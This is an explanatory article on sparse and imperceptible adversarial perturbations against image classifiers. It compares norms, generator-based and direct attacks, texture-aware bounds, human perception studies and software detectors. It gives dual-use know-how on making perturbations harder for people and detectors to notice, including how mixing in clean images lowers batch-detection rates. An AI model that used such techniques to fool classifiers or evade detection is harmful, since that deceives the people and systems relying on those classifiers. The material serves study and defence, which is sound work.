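# Sparse and imperceptible adversarial examples: perturbations from generators and control over the number of changed pixels

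## What makes an adversarial example sparse, dense or imperceptible?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which compute a score for each class from an image x and output the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, an array of numbers with the same shape as the image, and succeeds if the model classifies x correctly but x + δ incorrectly.

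A sparse perturbation changes few of the image's pixels, and a dense one changes nearly all of them. A program can check either property by counting the pixels that δ changes. A perturbation is imperceptible if people don't notice it under stated viewing conditions. Papers often conflate these terms, but a sparse perturbation can be easy to see. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) includes an image in which only 0.04% of the pixels differ from the original, yet the changed pixels are plainly visible.

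### Access, targets and two ways of making a perturbation

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradient, which is how fast the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) changes as each input value changes. Black-box attacks work without the target model's gradient. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) divides them into query-based and transfer-based attacks. A query-based attacker sends altered images to the model and reads back its labels or scores. A transfer-based attacker makes the perturbation on their own source model, without querying the target, and then tries it on the unseen target model.

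In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model should give, whereas in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. "Targeted" therefore refers to the class, not to the target model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the attacker steers towards a chosen class only to guide the search and accepts any misclassification. Targeted attacks are much harder. In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) fooled Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, on 61% of test images when any error counted. The rate fell to 34% when the answer had to be "vulture" and 35% when it had to be "bubble", even though the targeted versions changed somewhat more pixels.

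Direct optimisation solves a separate problem for each image. The best-known method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a gradient step that raises the loss, then projects the result back inside the allowed limits. Some direct attacks maximise the loss within fixed limits, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer.

A generator is a network trained on many images to turn any new image into a perturbation in one forward pass. Because its parameters reflect a whole distribution of images, He and colleagues expect its perturbations to work better on unseen models. However, a generator gives less control over the number of pixels changed in each image. That number depends on what the generator learned in training, whereas a direct attack can count the pixels it has changed and stop.

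### Four measures of the same perturbation

The usual measures of δ, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

- the ℓ0 count, the number of non-zero entries;
- the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes;
- the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any one value.

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ doesn't change its value, but people usually call it one. A 224×224 colour image has 50,176 pixels and, with three channels each, 150,528 values. Suppose one perturbation turns a single black pixel white, and another raises every value by 4/255 in an image whose values are all low enough to allow it.

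| | One black pixel turned white | Every value raised by 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | 1 | 50,176 |
| Changed colour values | 3 | 150,528 |
| Density | 0.002% | 100% |
| ℓ1 | 3 | about 2,361 |
| ℓ2 | about 1.73 | about 6.1 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | about 0.016 |

The single-pixel perturbation is smaller than the second perturbation by every measure except ℓ∞, by which it is 64 times as large. A magnitude bound (ε) of 8/255, a common limit on the change to any colour value, allows only the second perturbation, while a pixel budget (k) of ten changed pixels allows only the single-pixel one. Density is the share of an image's pixels that differ from the original.

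Many methods of both kinds split the perturbation into two factors, δ = r ⊙ m, where r holds the sizes of the changes and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask m is 1 at each pixel the attack can change and 0 elsewhere. He and colleagues use this split in a generator, and Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, use it in a direct attack. During optimisation the mask is usually soft, with values between 0 and 1 that can be adjusted using the gradient. Rounding makes it hard, and only a hard mask gives a pixel count. Even then the count is an upper limit, because r may be zero where the mask is 1.

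### Which entries the best change touches

An image with only four values can show why some limits lead to dense perturbations and others to sparse ones. If the loss is linear near the image, with gradient (4, 3, 1, 0.5), raising the first value by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the loss and raising the last by 0.1 adds 0.05. The effects of changing several values add together.

Under a magnitude bound of ε = 0.1, the attacker should raise all four values by 0.1, for a gain of 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.85. The last entry adds little, but it is still worth changing because the bound doesn't limit how many values change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued more generally that the best change to a linear model's input under an ℓ∞ bound follows the sign of every weight. The effect of this change can grow in proportion to the number of inputs while the largest single change stays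 the same, so many small changes can add up in an image with 150,528 values.

Changing only the two of the four entries with the largest gradients gains 0.70, which is 82% of the full effect. To reach 0.85, the attacker must change each of the two by 0.85/7, or about 0.121, instead of 0.1. The increase is small because these two entries have much larger gradients than the others. If all four gradients were equal, changing only two entries would require doubling the change to each.

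Experiments on real classifiers show the same trade-off between how many pixels change and how much each one changes. In tests by He and colleagues, two direct attacks ran at their default settings against Inception-v3: GreedyFool, and SparseFool by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard. Both attacks continue until the model errs, and both fooled it on almost every image. When colour values could change over their whole range, SparseFool changed 0.26% of the pixels on average and GreedyFool changed 0.11%. When changes were limited to 10 on the 0–255 scale, these averages rose to 1.65% and 0.55%.

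Other norms distribute the change differently. Comparing them on the four-entry image requires scaling the budgets, because a change of 0.1 in every entry has an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.4. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) propose this scaling in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and show that the gain equals the budget times a "dual" norm of the gradient. This dual norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget (8.5 here), the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget (about 5.12), and the largest absolute value for an ℓ1 budget (4).

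That rule does not account for the limits of 0 and 1 on colour values. The right-hand half of the next table applies these limits to an image with values (0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the most influential entry can rise by only 0.05.

| Limit on δ | Best change, no limits on values | Gain | Best change, values stay within 0 and 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ at most 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.85 | (0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.65 |
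| ℓ2 at most 0.2 | (0.156, 0.117, 0.039, 0.020) | 1.02 | (0.05, 0.181, 0.060, 0.030) | 0.82 |
| ℓ1 at most 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.60 | (0.05, 0.35, 0, 0) | 1.25 |
| One entry, any size | first entry, as far as possible | unlimited | (0, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1.50 |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 solutions change every entry that can still change, whether or not values are limited to a range. The ℓ1 solution puts the whole change on the entry with the largest gradient until that entry reaches its limit, then moves to the entry with the next largest. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives this rule and estimates that the number of entries it changes on random images is somewhat more than twice the ℓ1 budget. For the common budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 images, that is a few dozen of each image's 3,072 values.

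Unlike the other rows, the bottom row limits how many entries can change but not by how much, so the gain is unbounded unless the values are also limited. With limits on the values, the second entry is the best single one to change, because the choice depends on the gradient multiplied by how far the entry can still move, and the first entry can barely move.

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change, but how that change is spread depends largely on the optimiser. The third row describes one step on a linear loss, so it doesn't show that an ℓ1 budget is as good as a pixel budget for a real attack, which takes many steps on a curved loss. Zhong and Liu warn that ℓ1-bounded perturbations need not be sparse. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this directly by keeping the ℓ1 budgets of three attacks and capping the change to any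 single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median 97% of the original success rate, while the "effective support" nearly tripled. Effective support is the squared ℓ1 norm divided by the squared ℓ2 norm, a smooth stand-in for the number of changed values (it is 3 for the white pixel above and 150,528 for the uniform shift).

### Counting traps

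Published counts are hard to compare, partly because papers use different units. Croce and Hein's 2019 definition for colour images counts a pixel once if any of its three channels differs, and Zhong and Liu follow it, as does most work on pixel budgets. Shirian and colleagues, like other work on ℓ1, treat each channel of each pixel as a separate coordinate. A perturbation that changes 300 channel values may therefore change between 100 and 300 pixels.

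The number of changed pixels can depend on whether they are counted before or after the image is saved. Image files commonly store each colour value as one of 256 levels, 1/255 (about 0.004) apart, while attack code works with finer values. Adding 0.001 to every value changes all 50,176 pixels in memory but none in the saved file, because each value rounds back to its original level. Rounding can therefore lower the count, and it can also undo the attack. Clipping values to the valid range does more damage to sparse perturbations, which rely on a few large changes. Modas and colleagues tried an ℓ1 attack that ignored the range. It fooled the VGG-16 classifier almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but its success rate was 13% after they clipped the values to the range 0–255. The safe order is to clip and round before counting the pixels and testing the classifier.

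An average density can also hide large differences between images. A dataset average of 10% could come from one image at 2% and another at 18%, and an attacker limited to 10% per image would have failed on the second. Song and Jung measured two generators with average densities of 10.86% and 11.69% and found that, for each, more than 60% of the perturbations exceeded 10%. Some had to, since both averages are above 10%, but the averages alone don't reveal how many. Modas and colleagues instead report the median over only the images that their attack fooled, and a few difficult images that need very many pixels have little effect on a median.

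"Sparsity" can mean either how few pixels are changed or how many, an ambiguity that "density" does not have. In the tables of He and colleagues, the column headed "Sparsity (%)" gives the share of pixels changed, so a lower sparsity means a sparser perturbation, and their text speaks of "a dense attack with a 100% sparsity". Song and Jung also define sparsity as average pixel density. *Mind the Box* uses both senses in one sentence when it says that its attack starts with updates of "low sparsity", meaning many non-zero entries, and then reduces the sparsity, meaning fewer non-zero entries.

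Finally, the percentage of changed pixels means little without the image size. Ten per cent of a 224×224 image is about 5,018 pixels, which is a lot for a sparse attack. The best-known figure from He and colleagues, 0.46%, is for 299×299 images and comes to about 411 pixels. Their version for ResNet-50, which takes 224×224 images, has a higher density of 0.59% but changes only about 296 pixels.

### Why the best k pixels are hard to find

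If the loss were linear, an attack could choose the best k pixels by scoring each pixel separately and taking the top k. The score would multiply each channel value's gradient by how far that value can move in the direction that helps the attack, then add the results for the pixel's three channels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses this score to rank candidate pixels. It also explains that the ranking can mislead because fully changing a pixel is a large move, and the loss may depart from the gradient's prediction over that distance. Pixels also interact, so two that have little effect separately may have a large effect together, and the best pair may not include the best single pixel.

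Without a reliable ranking, the only sure method is to try every set of k pixels. A 224×224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. For k = 20, it has about 4 × 10^75 sets, and even a 32×32 image has more than 10^41. For each set, the attacker must also find the best colour values.

Gradient methods also cannot move gradually from one set of pixels to another without breaking the budget. Halfway between a perturbation that changes only pixel A and one that changes only pixel B is a perturbation that changes both, which exceeds a budget of one pixel. This makes the set of permitted perturbations non-convex, which is why Zhong and Liu find that ordinary PGD does poorly under a pixel budget. Modas and colleagues note that the related problem of finding the fewest pixels that fool a model is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with image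 size. Practical attacks look for a good set of pixels, usually without proof that no better one exists.

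## Does changing fewer pixels make a perturbation harder to see?

Changing fewer pixels does not by itself make a perturbation harder to see, because the pixels that do change must change by more to fool the model. Their location also matters, since people overlook changes in grass or fur that they would notice in a clear sky. Researchers have designed several attacks to place changes where they are harder to see, but have mostly judged the results from example pictures instead of testing viewers.

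### Fewer pixels, larger changes

In *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how the size of a perturbation varies with the number of values changed. Their attack selects k colour values in an image, which they call pixels, and looks for the smallest change to them, by the ℓ2 norm, that produces a chosen wrong class. They varied k from 20 to 500 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 50,000 on ImageNet images with 268,203 values each. At each k, they strengthened the perturbation until the attack succeeded. As k grew, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms fell and the ℓ1 norm rose.

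The four-value image with gradient (4, 3, 1, 0.5) shows the same pattern. Suppose the attacker must raise the loss by 0.85 and uses the smallest possible ℓ2 norm:

| Values changed | Smallest sufficient change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.213, 0, 0, 0) | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| 2 | (0.136, 0.102, 0, 0) | 0.136 | 0.170 | 0.238 |
| 3 | (0.131, 0.098, 0.033, 0) | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.262 |
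| 4 | (0.130, 0.097, 0.032, 0.016) | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.275 |

Spreading a perturbation over more entries reduces the largest change but increases the total change, because the added entries have smaller gradients and must change more for the same effect. The sparsest perturbation is therefore the smallest in ℓ1 norm but the largest in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so we can't tell which perturbation is harder to see just by asking which is smaller.

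In the tests by He and colleagues, pixel counts rose as the magnitude bound tightened. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the rise is not proportional. Its attack needed a median of 27 pixels with the full range of 255 levels, 222.5 with a limit of 10 levels, and 1,121 (1.3% of the image) with a limit of 2.5. Cutting the limit from 255 levels to 10, a factor of about 25, multiplied the pixel count by about eight, while cutting it from 10 to 2.5, a factor of four, multiplied the count by five.

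An ℓp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, and p can lie between 1 and 2. If the loss is linear and colour values have no limits, the size of the best change to each entry under an ℓp budget is proportional to the size of its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). In the four-value image, p = 2 puts 47% of the total change on the first entry and 6% on the last. At p = 1.3 the shares are 72% and less than 0.1%. The ℓ0 count is 4 in both cases, although two entries hardly change at p = 1.3.

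For this reason, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured sparsity by how unevenly the change is spread across a perturbation. One of their two measures is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They also measured smoothness, for instance by how little a perturbation changes when blurred. They tested nine models on four datasets with p from 1 to 2, and set each attack's strength so that accuracy fell to a third of its usual level.

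Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4, while sparsity peaked near p = 1.3. Duhme and colleagues conclude that values between 1.3 and 1.5 give the best trade-off, with the best value near 1.3 for convolutional networks and often somewhat higher for transformers. They say sparsity doesn't keep rising as p falls to 1 mainly because they used one algorithm at p = 1 and another above it.

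They did not test this with viewers. They treat sparsity and smoothness as signs of perceptual quality because earlier work makes that link. Their measures also depend only on δ, so a perturbation gets the same score on a photograph of sky as on one of gravel.

### Hiding changes in texture

A faint pattern is harder to see against another pattern, such as gravel, than against a plain surface, such as sky. Vision scientists call this effect contrast masking, and Fan and colleagues cite a 1980 study of it by Legge and Foley.

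Croce and Hein show two altered copies of one photograph, each with 2.7% of its pixels changed. In the first copy, the limit on the size of a change is the same for every pixel, and the changes are plainly visible. In the second, the limit depends on the texture around each pixel, and Croce and Hein judge the changes imperceptible. Since the fraction of pixels changed is the same in both copies, the difference in visibility must come from where the changes are and how large they are.

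To compute the bound for each pixel, they take the standard deviation of three values, the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and then that of the pixel and its neighbours above and below. The square root of the smaller result is σ. A greyscale pixel can change by at most κσ, where κ sets the overall strength. The next table uses κ = 0.4 and divides by three when computing the standard deviation.

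| Patch | Left, centre, right | Above, centre, below | Smaller standard deviation | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly flat | 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.49, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.027 (7 levels of 255) |
| Textured | 0.30, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.170 | 0.165 (42 levels) |
| Vertical edge | 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

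The textured patch varies 36 times as much as the nearly flat one, but its bound is only six times as large because the bound uses a square root. Without the square root, the pixel in the nearly flat patch could change by only about half a level, and rounding would erase the change. Croce and Hein used it to give the attack more room, but only a test with viewers can show whether people notice a change of seven levels in a nearly flat area.

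The last row shows why the rule uses the smaller of the two standard deviations. Along a vertical edge, the values vary from left to right but not from top to bottom. An odd pixel on such a straight line is easy to spot, so the rule forbids changes there. Along a diagonal edge, the values vary in both directions, and the rule allows changes.

In colour images, the rule multiplies each channel of a pixel by (1 + λσ) instead of adding to it, so a black pixel stays black. Each channel has its own σ, but the pixel's three channels share a single λ between −κ and κ. The channels therefore rise or fall together, which mostly changes the pixel's brightness rather than its hue.

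These limits make the attack weaker. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that limits the number of changed pixels cut an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy to 7.0% when it could change 10 pixels freely. With the texture bound, robust accuracy was still 27.6%, even with 100 pixels. On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues found that the bound lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 48% at the same budget of 100 pixels.

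Fan and colleagues use weights instead of bounds, so changes in flat areas are penalised more heavily but not forbidden. Their attack minimises the squared ℓ2 norm of w ⊙ δ together with the attack loss, so a pixel with a larger weight w tends to change less. They set w to 1 divided by the local variation in a 3×3 neighbourhood. They call this variation the variance, but their formula takes a square root, which makes it a standard deviation. A second version also divides by the neighbourhood's mean brightness, which increases the penalty for changing dark areas.

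The two approaches treat straight edges differently. If the vertical-edge row in the table repeats above and below, the 3×3 neighbourhood has a standard deviation of 0.28, more than the textured patch has in either direction. Fan and colleagues' weight there is low, so their attack can change the edge with little penalty, while Croce and Hein's bound is zero, which allows no change.

Dong and colleagues object that a formula based on a 3×3 patch ignores the content of the image. GreedyFool instead uses a "distortion map", which gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how visible a change there would be. A generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other, learns the map in these steps:

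1. The generator takes an image and outputs a map ϱ.
2. The program adds random noise of up to 8/255 to the image, multiplied at each pixel by 1 − ϱ, so that pixels with a high score get little noise.
3. The discriminator learns to distinguish clean images from noisy ones, and the generator learns to make the noisy ones pass as clean.
4. A small penalty on ϱ stops the generator from setting every score to 1, which would remove all the noise.

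The score is low where the discriminator has trouble detecting noise. When GreedyFool picks pixels, it excludes the 30% with the highest scores, leaves the lowest quarter unrestricted, and scales down the gradients of the rest. With changes limited to 10 levels, using these scores raised the median number of changed pixels from 161 to 222.5, but the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate adversarial images from clean ones fell from 75% to 68%.

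The map thus shows what is hard for one network to detect, and that network was trained using only small random noise, so the map may poorly predict how visible a 200-level change to a pixel is.

None of this shows what people see. Croce and Hein support their claim with example pictures, and Fan and colleagues show where the largest changes fall in one photograph of a conch. Dong and colleagues measured detection by software because, they argue, perturbations this small are easy to make invisible to humans. Yet they also describe SparseFool's unrestricted changes, which have a median of 81 pixels, as obvious to a human. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) also write that attacks that limit only the number of changes are often perceptible.

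### What viewers notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a perturbation had to be before people noticed it. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each person started with a 299×299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. Of the ten perturbations for each photograph, eight were artificial patterns that moved chosen values towards the middle of the range. The other two came from the dense attacks PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image in a single gradient step.

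The table gives the median change, on the 0–255 scale, at which people noticed the perturbation. The panda and macaw figures come from spreading the published norms over the values involved.

| Photograph | What changed | Colour values | Change when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red channel of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red channel of 288 pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | All channels in a block of 8×12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
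| Cat | All channels in a block of 101×101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda | All channels of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | FGSM perturbation | up to 268,203 | about 4 on average |
| Macaw | Every value in the image | 268,203 | 8.5 |
| Macaw | PGD perturbation | up to 268,203 | about 2 (root mean square) |

The number of changed values affects how visible a perturbation is. On the cat, people noticed the large block at a third of the change they needed to notice the small one, and many never noticed a single changed red value, even when it moved by 128 levels. But the count alone doesn't predict what people see. Three perturbations of 288 values on the cat had thresholds from 35 to 62, depending on position and colour. On the macaw, people noticed PGD's noise at about a quarter of the change they needed to notice a shift of every value towards the middle.

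These thresholds suggest that sparse attacks without a magnitude bound can make visible changes. The 96 scattered pixels on the panda are only 0.1% of the image, yet people noticed them when their values changed by 31 levels. Such an attack can change a value by up to 255. However, the test was stricter than most real situations because viewers could switch back to the original and watch the change appear. Someone who sees only the altered picture would probably miss more. The sparse patterns were also artificial, and the test used only three photographs.

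Sen and colleagues conclude that no pixel norm matches human perception. The ℓ3 norm came closest of the measures they tried, but it did not fit well. They also describe an earlier study by Sharif and colleagues, in which people could classify two altered thumbnails differently even though both were equally far from the original by the ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still recognised what was in a tiny image, and people usually notice a change well before it stops them recognising the content. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that the images people pick as most similar to an original can differ from those ranked closest by the ℓ1 norm.

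Learned measures do better on some attacks. LPIPS, a widely used one, compares two images by the responses they produce inside a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, compared LPIPS distance with human judgements of seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and found that it tracked how visible the attacks were. The seven included ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, colour changes and small spatial distortions, but none limited the number of changed pixels, so the result may not hold for a few isolated bright pixels. Learned measures can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes can often reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third. A low LPIPS score is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation is hard to see if the attack was optimised to lower that score.

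More recent studies with viewers have mostly used dense perturbations. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs of faces side by side, with 30 pairs at each magnitude bound. At a bound of 4/255, they did no better than chance.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents an attack on models that process both images and text, tested larger changes. Ten groups of participants each saw 25 altered and 25 clean images, one at a time. They identified 42% of the altered images at a bound of 16 levels and 27% at 8. They also mistook clean images for altered ones, more often at 8 levels than at 16, so the detection rates alone are not enough to judge how visible the changes were.

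In a second test, ten participants looked at 40 altered images and each picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They chose 84% of the images made by one attack and about 30% of those made by each of two others, although all the attacks had the same ℓ∞ bound of 16 levels. Attacks with the same bound can therefore differ greatly in how visible they are. The percentages are not detection rates, because everyone had to pick half of the images, which fixed the average at 50%.

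The closest test of the idea behind the texture bounds used patches, which change one connected region instead of scattered pixels. *IAP* (2025) chooses both the location and the content of a patch to make it hard to see. In its study, 28 people with a background in machine learning each compared 20 pairs of clean and altered images. They picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time for IAP and 94.5% of the time for an ordinary patch attack. This is good evidence that informed viewers can miss a localised change even with the original beside it, but it doesn't show that they would miss scattered changes made under Croce and Hein's bound or GreedyFool's map.

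Methods for such a test already exist. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) recruited 330 people online and mixed clean images with versions altered at four strengths, which makes it possible to measure false alarms as well as detections. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers reusable code, more than 30,000 ratings and a fixed margin within which an attack counts as imperceptible. It covers attacks with no limit on pixel changes and found early signs that a high success rate does not go with low visibility. Using either design to test sparse attacks would mostly require swapping in different images.

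### What software notices

A program may easily find a perturbation that people miss. Dong and colleagues tested two kinds of detector on single images. One came from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, and looks for traces of small changes. The other was a neural network trained to separate a given attack's images from clean ones, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

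| Attack | Changed pixels | Largest change (levels) | Steganalysis detection rate | Trained network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 80,372 | 1 | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| SparseFool | 81 | 255 | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| GreedyFool | 27 | 255 | 61.5% | 94.0% |
| GreedyFool | 222.5 | 10 | 54.0% | 67.9% |
| GreedyFool | 472 | 5 | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| GreedyFool | 1,121 | 2.5 | 57.2% | 50.0% |

The steganalysis detector found nearly all the images in which almost every pixel had changed by at most one level, a change that few people would see. It did worse on sparse changes, which it was not designed to detect. The trained network was better at detecting sparse changes than small, widespread ones, and it easily found large isolated changes even when there were only 27.

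GreedyFool's perturbations were harder for the trained network to detect when they changed more pixels by smaller amounts. With changes of 2.5 levels, the network did no better than guessing, but its training may simply have failed, because the steganalysis detector did slightly better on these images than on those with changes of 5 or 10 levels. A defender who runs both detectors would be harder to fool than either detector's results suggest.

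Other detectors look for an attack across many images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with known clean ones. It measures how widely the classifier's internal features spread across the batch, and how much each image's features shift when it adds random noise. It sets the threshold so that a clean batch raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

The test flagged 99% of batches of 50 ImageNet images altered by PGD at a bound of 4/255, the strength at which the volunteers comparing faces were guessing. At 1/255, it flagged 22%. These perturbations were dense, but the test uses the classifier's features, not the number of changed pixels, so an attacker has no obvious way to evade it through sparsity alone.

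Mixing adversarial images with clean ones works better. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the test flagged every batch of 50 in which all the images were adversarial, but only 35% of batches in which four out of five were clean. An attacker who also optimised against the test lowered its detection rate to 82% for batches of ten, but the rate was almost 100% for batches of twenty. When the test flags a batch, the defender still has to find out which images caused the alarm.

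## Why do generators change almost every pixel?

Generators change almost every pixel because their training doesn't reward leaving pixels unchanged, and because a network with a smooth output rarely produces an exact zero. He et al. measured the share of pixels changed by two well-known generators, using Inception-v3 as the source model and a magnitude bound of 10 levels out of 255. One changed 98.98% of the pixels on average and the other 99.91%, which leaves about 910 and 80 pixels unchanged in a 299×299 image.

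The attack does not need to change almost every pixel. He and colleagues trained their own generator at the same bound with a weak sparsity penalty. It changed 39% of the pixels and fooled Inception-v3 on 99% of images, a higher rate than either dense generator achieved.

### The early generators

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to turn an image x into an adversarial image g(x) that a classifier f assigns to a chosen class. Their loss is a sum over all the training images:

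Σ [ β · L2(g(x), x) + L2(f(g(x)), r(f(x))) ]

The first term grows as the new image moves away from the original, and β sets its weight. The second compares the classifier's output on the new image with r(f(x)), an edited copy of its output on the original. The edit sets the chosen class to 1.5 times the highest probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the attacker wants the third, the edited copy is about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. Keeping the other classes in the same order should keep the change to the image small.

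"Adversarial Transformation Networks" trains some networks to output a perturbation and others to redraw the whole image. Neither kind has a fixed limit on how much it can change the image. Instead, the training loss includes a term, weighted by β, that penalizes differences from the original. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one network's success rate from 69% to 96%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals.

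Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, added a fixed limit ε on the perturbation's norm. They multiply the generator's output δ by min(1, ε/‖δ‖), which shrinks it whenever its norm exceeds ε. For untargeted attacks, one of their losses is −log H, where H is the cross-entropy, which rises as the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability. They also made "universal" perturbations, single patterns that fool the classifier on most images, by feeding the generator a fixed random pattern instead of an image.

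*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which adds a discriminator that learns to tell altered images from real ones. The generator's loss has one term for fooling the classifier, one for fooling the discriminator, and a hinge penalty on the size of the perturbation. The hinge is the average over the data of max(0, ‖δ‖₂ − c), so a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below c adds nothing to the loss. On MNIST, with no pixel value changing by more than 0.3, the full loss succeeded on 98.3% of images. The rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator and to 86.2% when a plain ℓ2 penalty replaced both the discriminator and the hinge. Poursaeed and colleagues had also tried a discriminator, for universal perturbations, but got worse results with it.

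*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) presents a generator meant to work on kinds of images it has never seen. The generator outputs a whole image, and the program clips each value to within ε of the original. The training loss subtracts the classifier's output on the clean image from its output on the altered one before computing the cross-entropy, so it rewards a change relative to the clean image. With a generator trained on paintings, this loss raised the share of ImageNet photographs that fooled the unseen VGG-16 from 79% to 87%.

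Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *CAG*, tried to concentrate the noise on the main object in the image. They used class activation maps, which show the image areas that most influence a classifier's score for a class. Their loss penalises any difference between the map for the true class on the clean image and the map for the chosen class on the altered one. Because these maps describe only the classifier's response, the penalty can be low even if δ also changes the background.

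| Generator | Output | Limit on the change | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja and Fischer | Image or perturbation | None fixed | Classifier's output; ℓ2 distance from the original |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Perturbation | Scaled to an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ bound | Classifier's output |
| Xiao and colleagues | Perturbation | Penalty on ℓ2 norms above c, with an ℓ∞ bound in the tests | Classifier's output; discriminator's output; ℓ2 norm |
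| Naseer and colleagues | Image | Clipped to within ε | Classifier's output relative to the clean image |
| Phan and colleagues | Perturbation | Scaled to a fixed ℓ2 norm | Classifier's output; activation maps |

None of these losses includes a count of changed pixels. He et al. measured a density of 98.98% for the generator of Poursaeed et al. and 99.91% for that of Naseer et al. They did not measure the other three generators, so we infer the density of those from how they work.

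### No reward for an untouched pixel

Under a magnitude bound, even the least useful entry is worth changing, as in the four-value example, because leaving it alone doesn't allow a larger change elsewhere. Poursaeed and colleagues found that, for universal perturbations, the generator used the largest permitted change at each pixel under an ℓ∞ bound but produced a bird-like pattern in one corner under an ℓ2 bound. However, the two generators also had different architectures, and the pictures have enhanced contrast. The pictures suggest that the norm affects where the changes go, but they don't show that the rest of the image was untouched.

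An ℓ2 penalty barely affects small values. For δ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.01), the ℓ2 norm is about 0.5 and its gradient is about (0.8, 0.6, 0.02). Gradient descent on the penalty shrinks the largest entry 40 times as fast as the smallest, and an entry's gradient approaches zero as the entry does. This reduces large changes and leaves small ones in place, which is the opposite of what a sparse attack needs. AdvGAN applies a hinge to the norm, so the penalty's gradient is zero once the norm is below c.

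An attack loss that stops rewarding changes once the classifier is wrong does little to reduce the number of changed pixels. The loss of Poursaeed and colleagues keeps falling as the classifier's answer gets worse, but the attack losses of Xiao and colleagues and of He and colleagues go flat once a wrong class has the highest score. Yet when He and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty from their generator, they measured a density of 100%, even though the generator had a separate mask that could have left pixels unchanged. A flat loss doesn't push the generator to add changes or to remove existing ones.

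### What an output layer can guarantee

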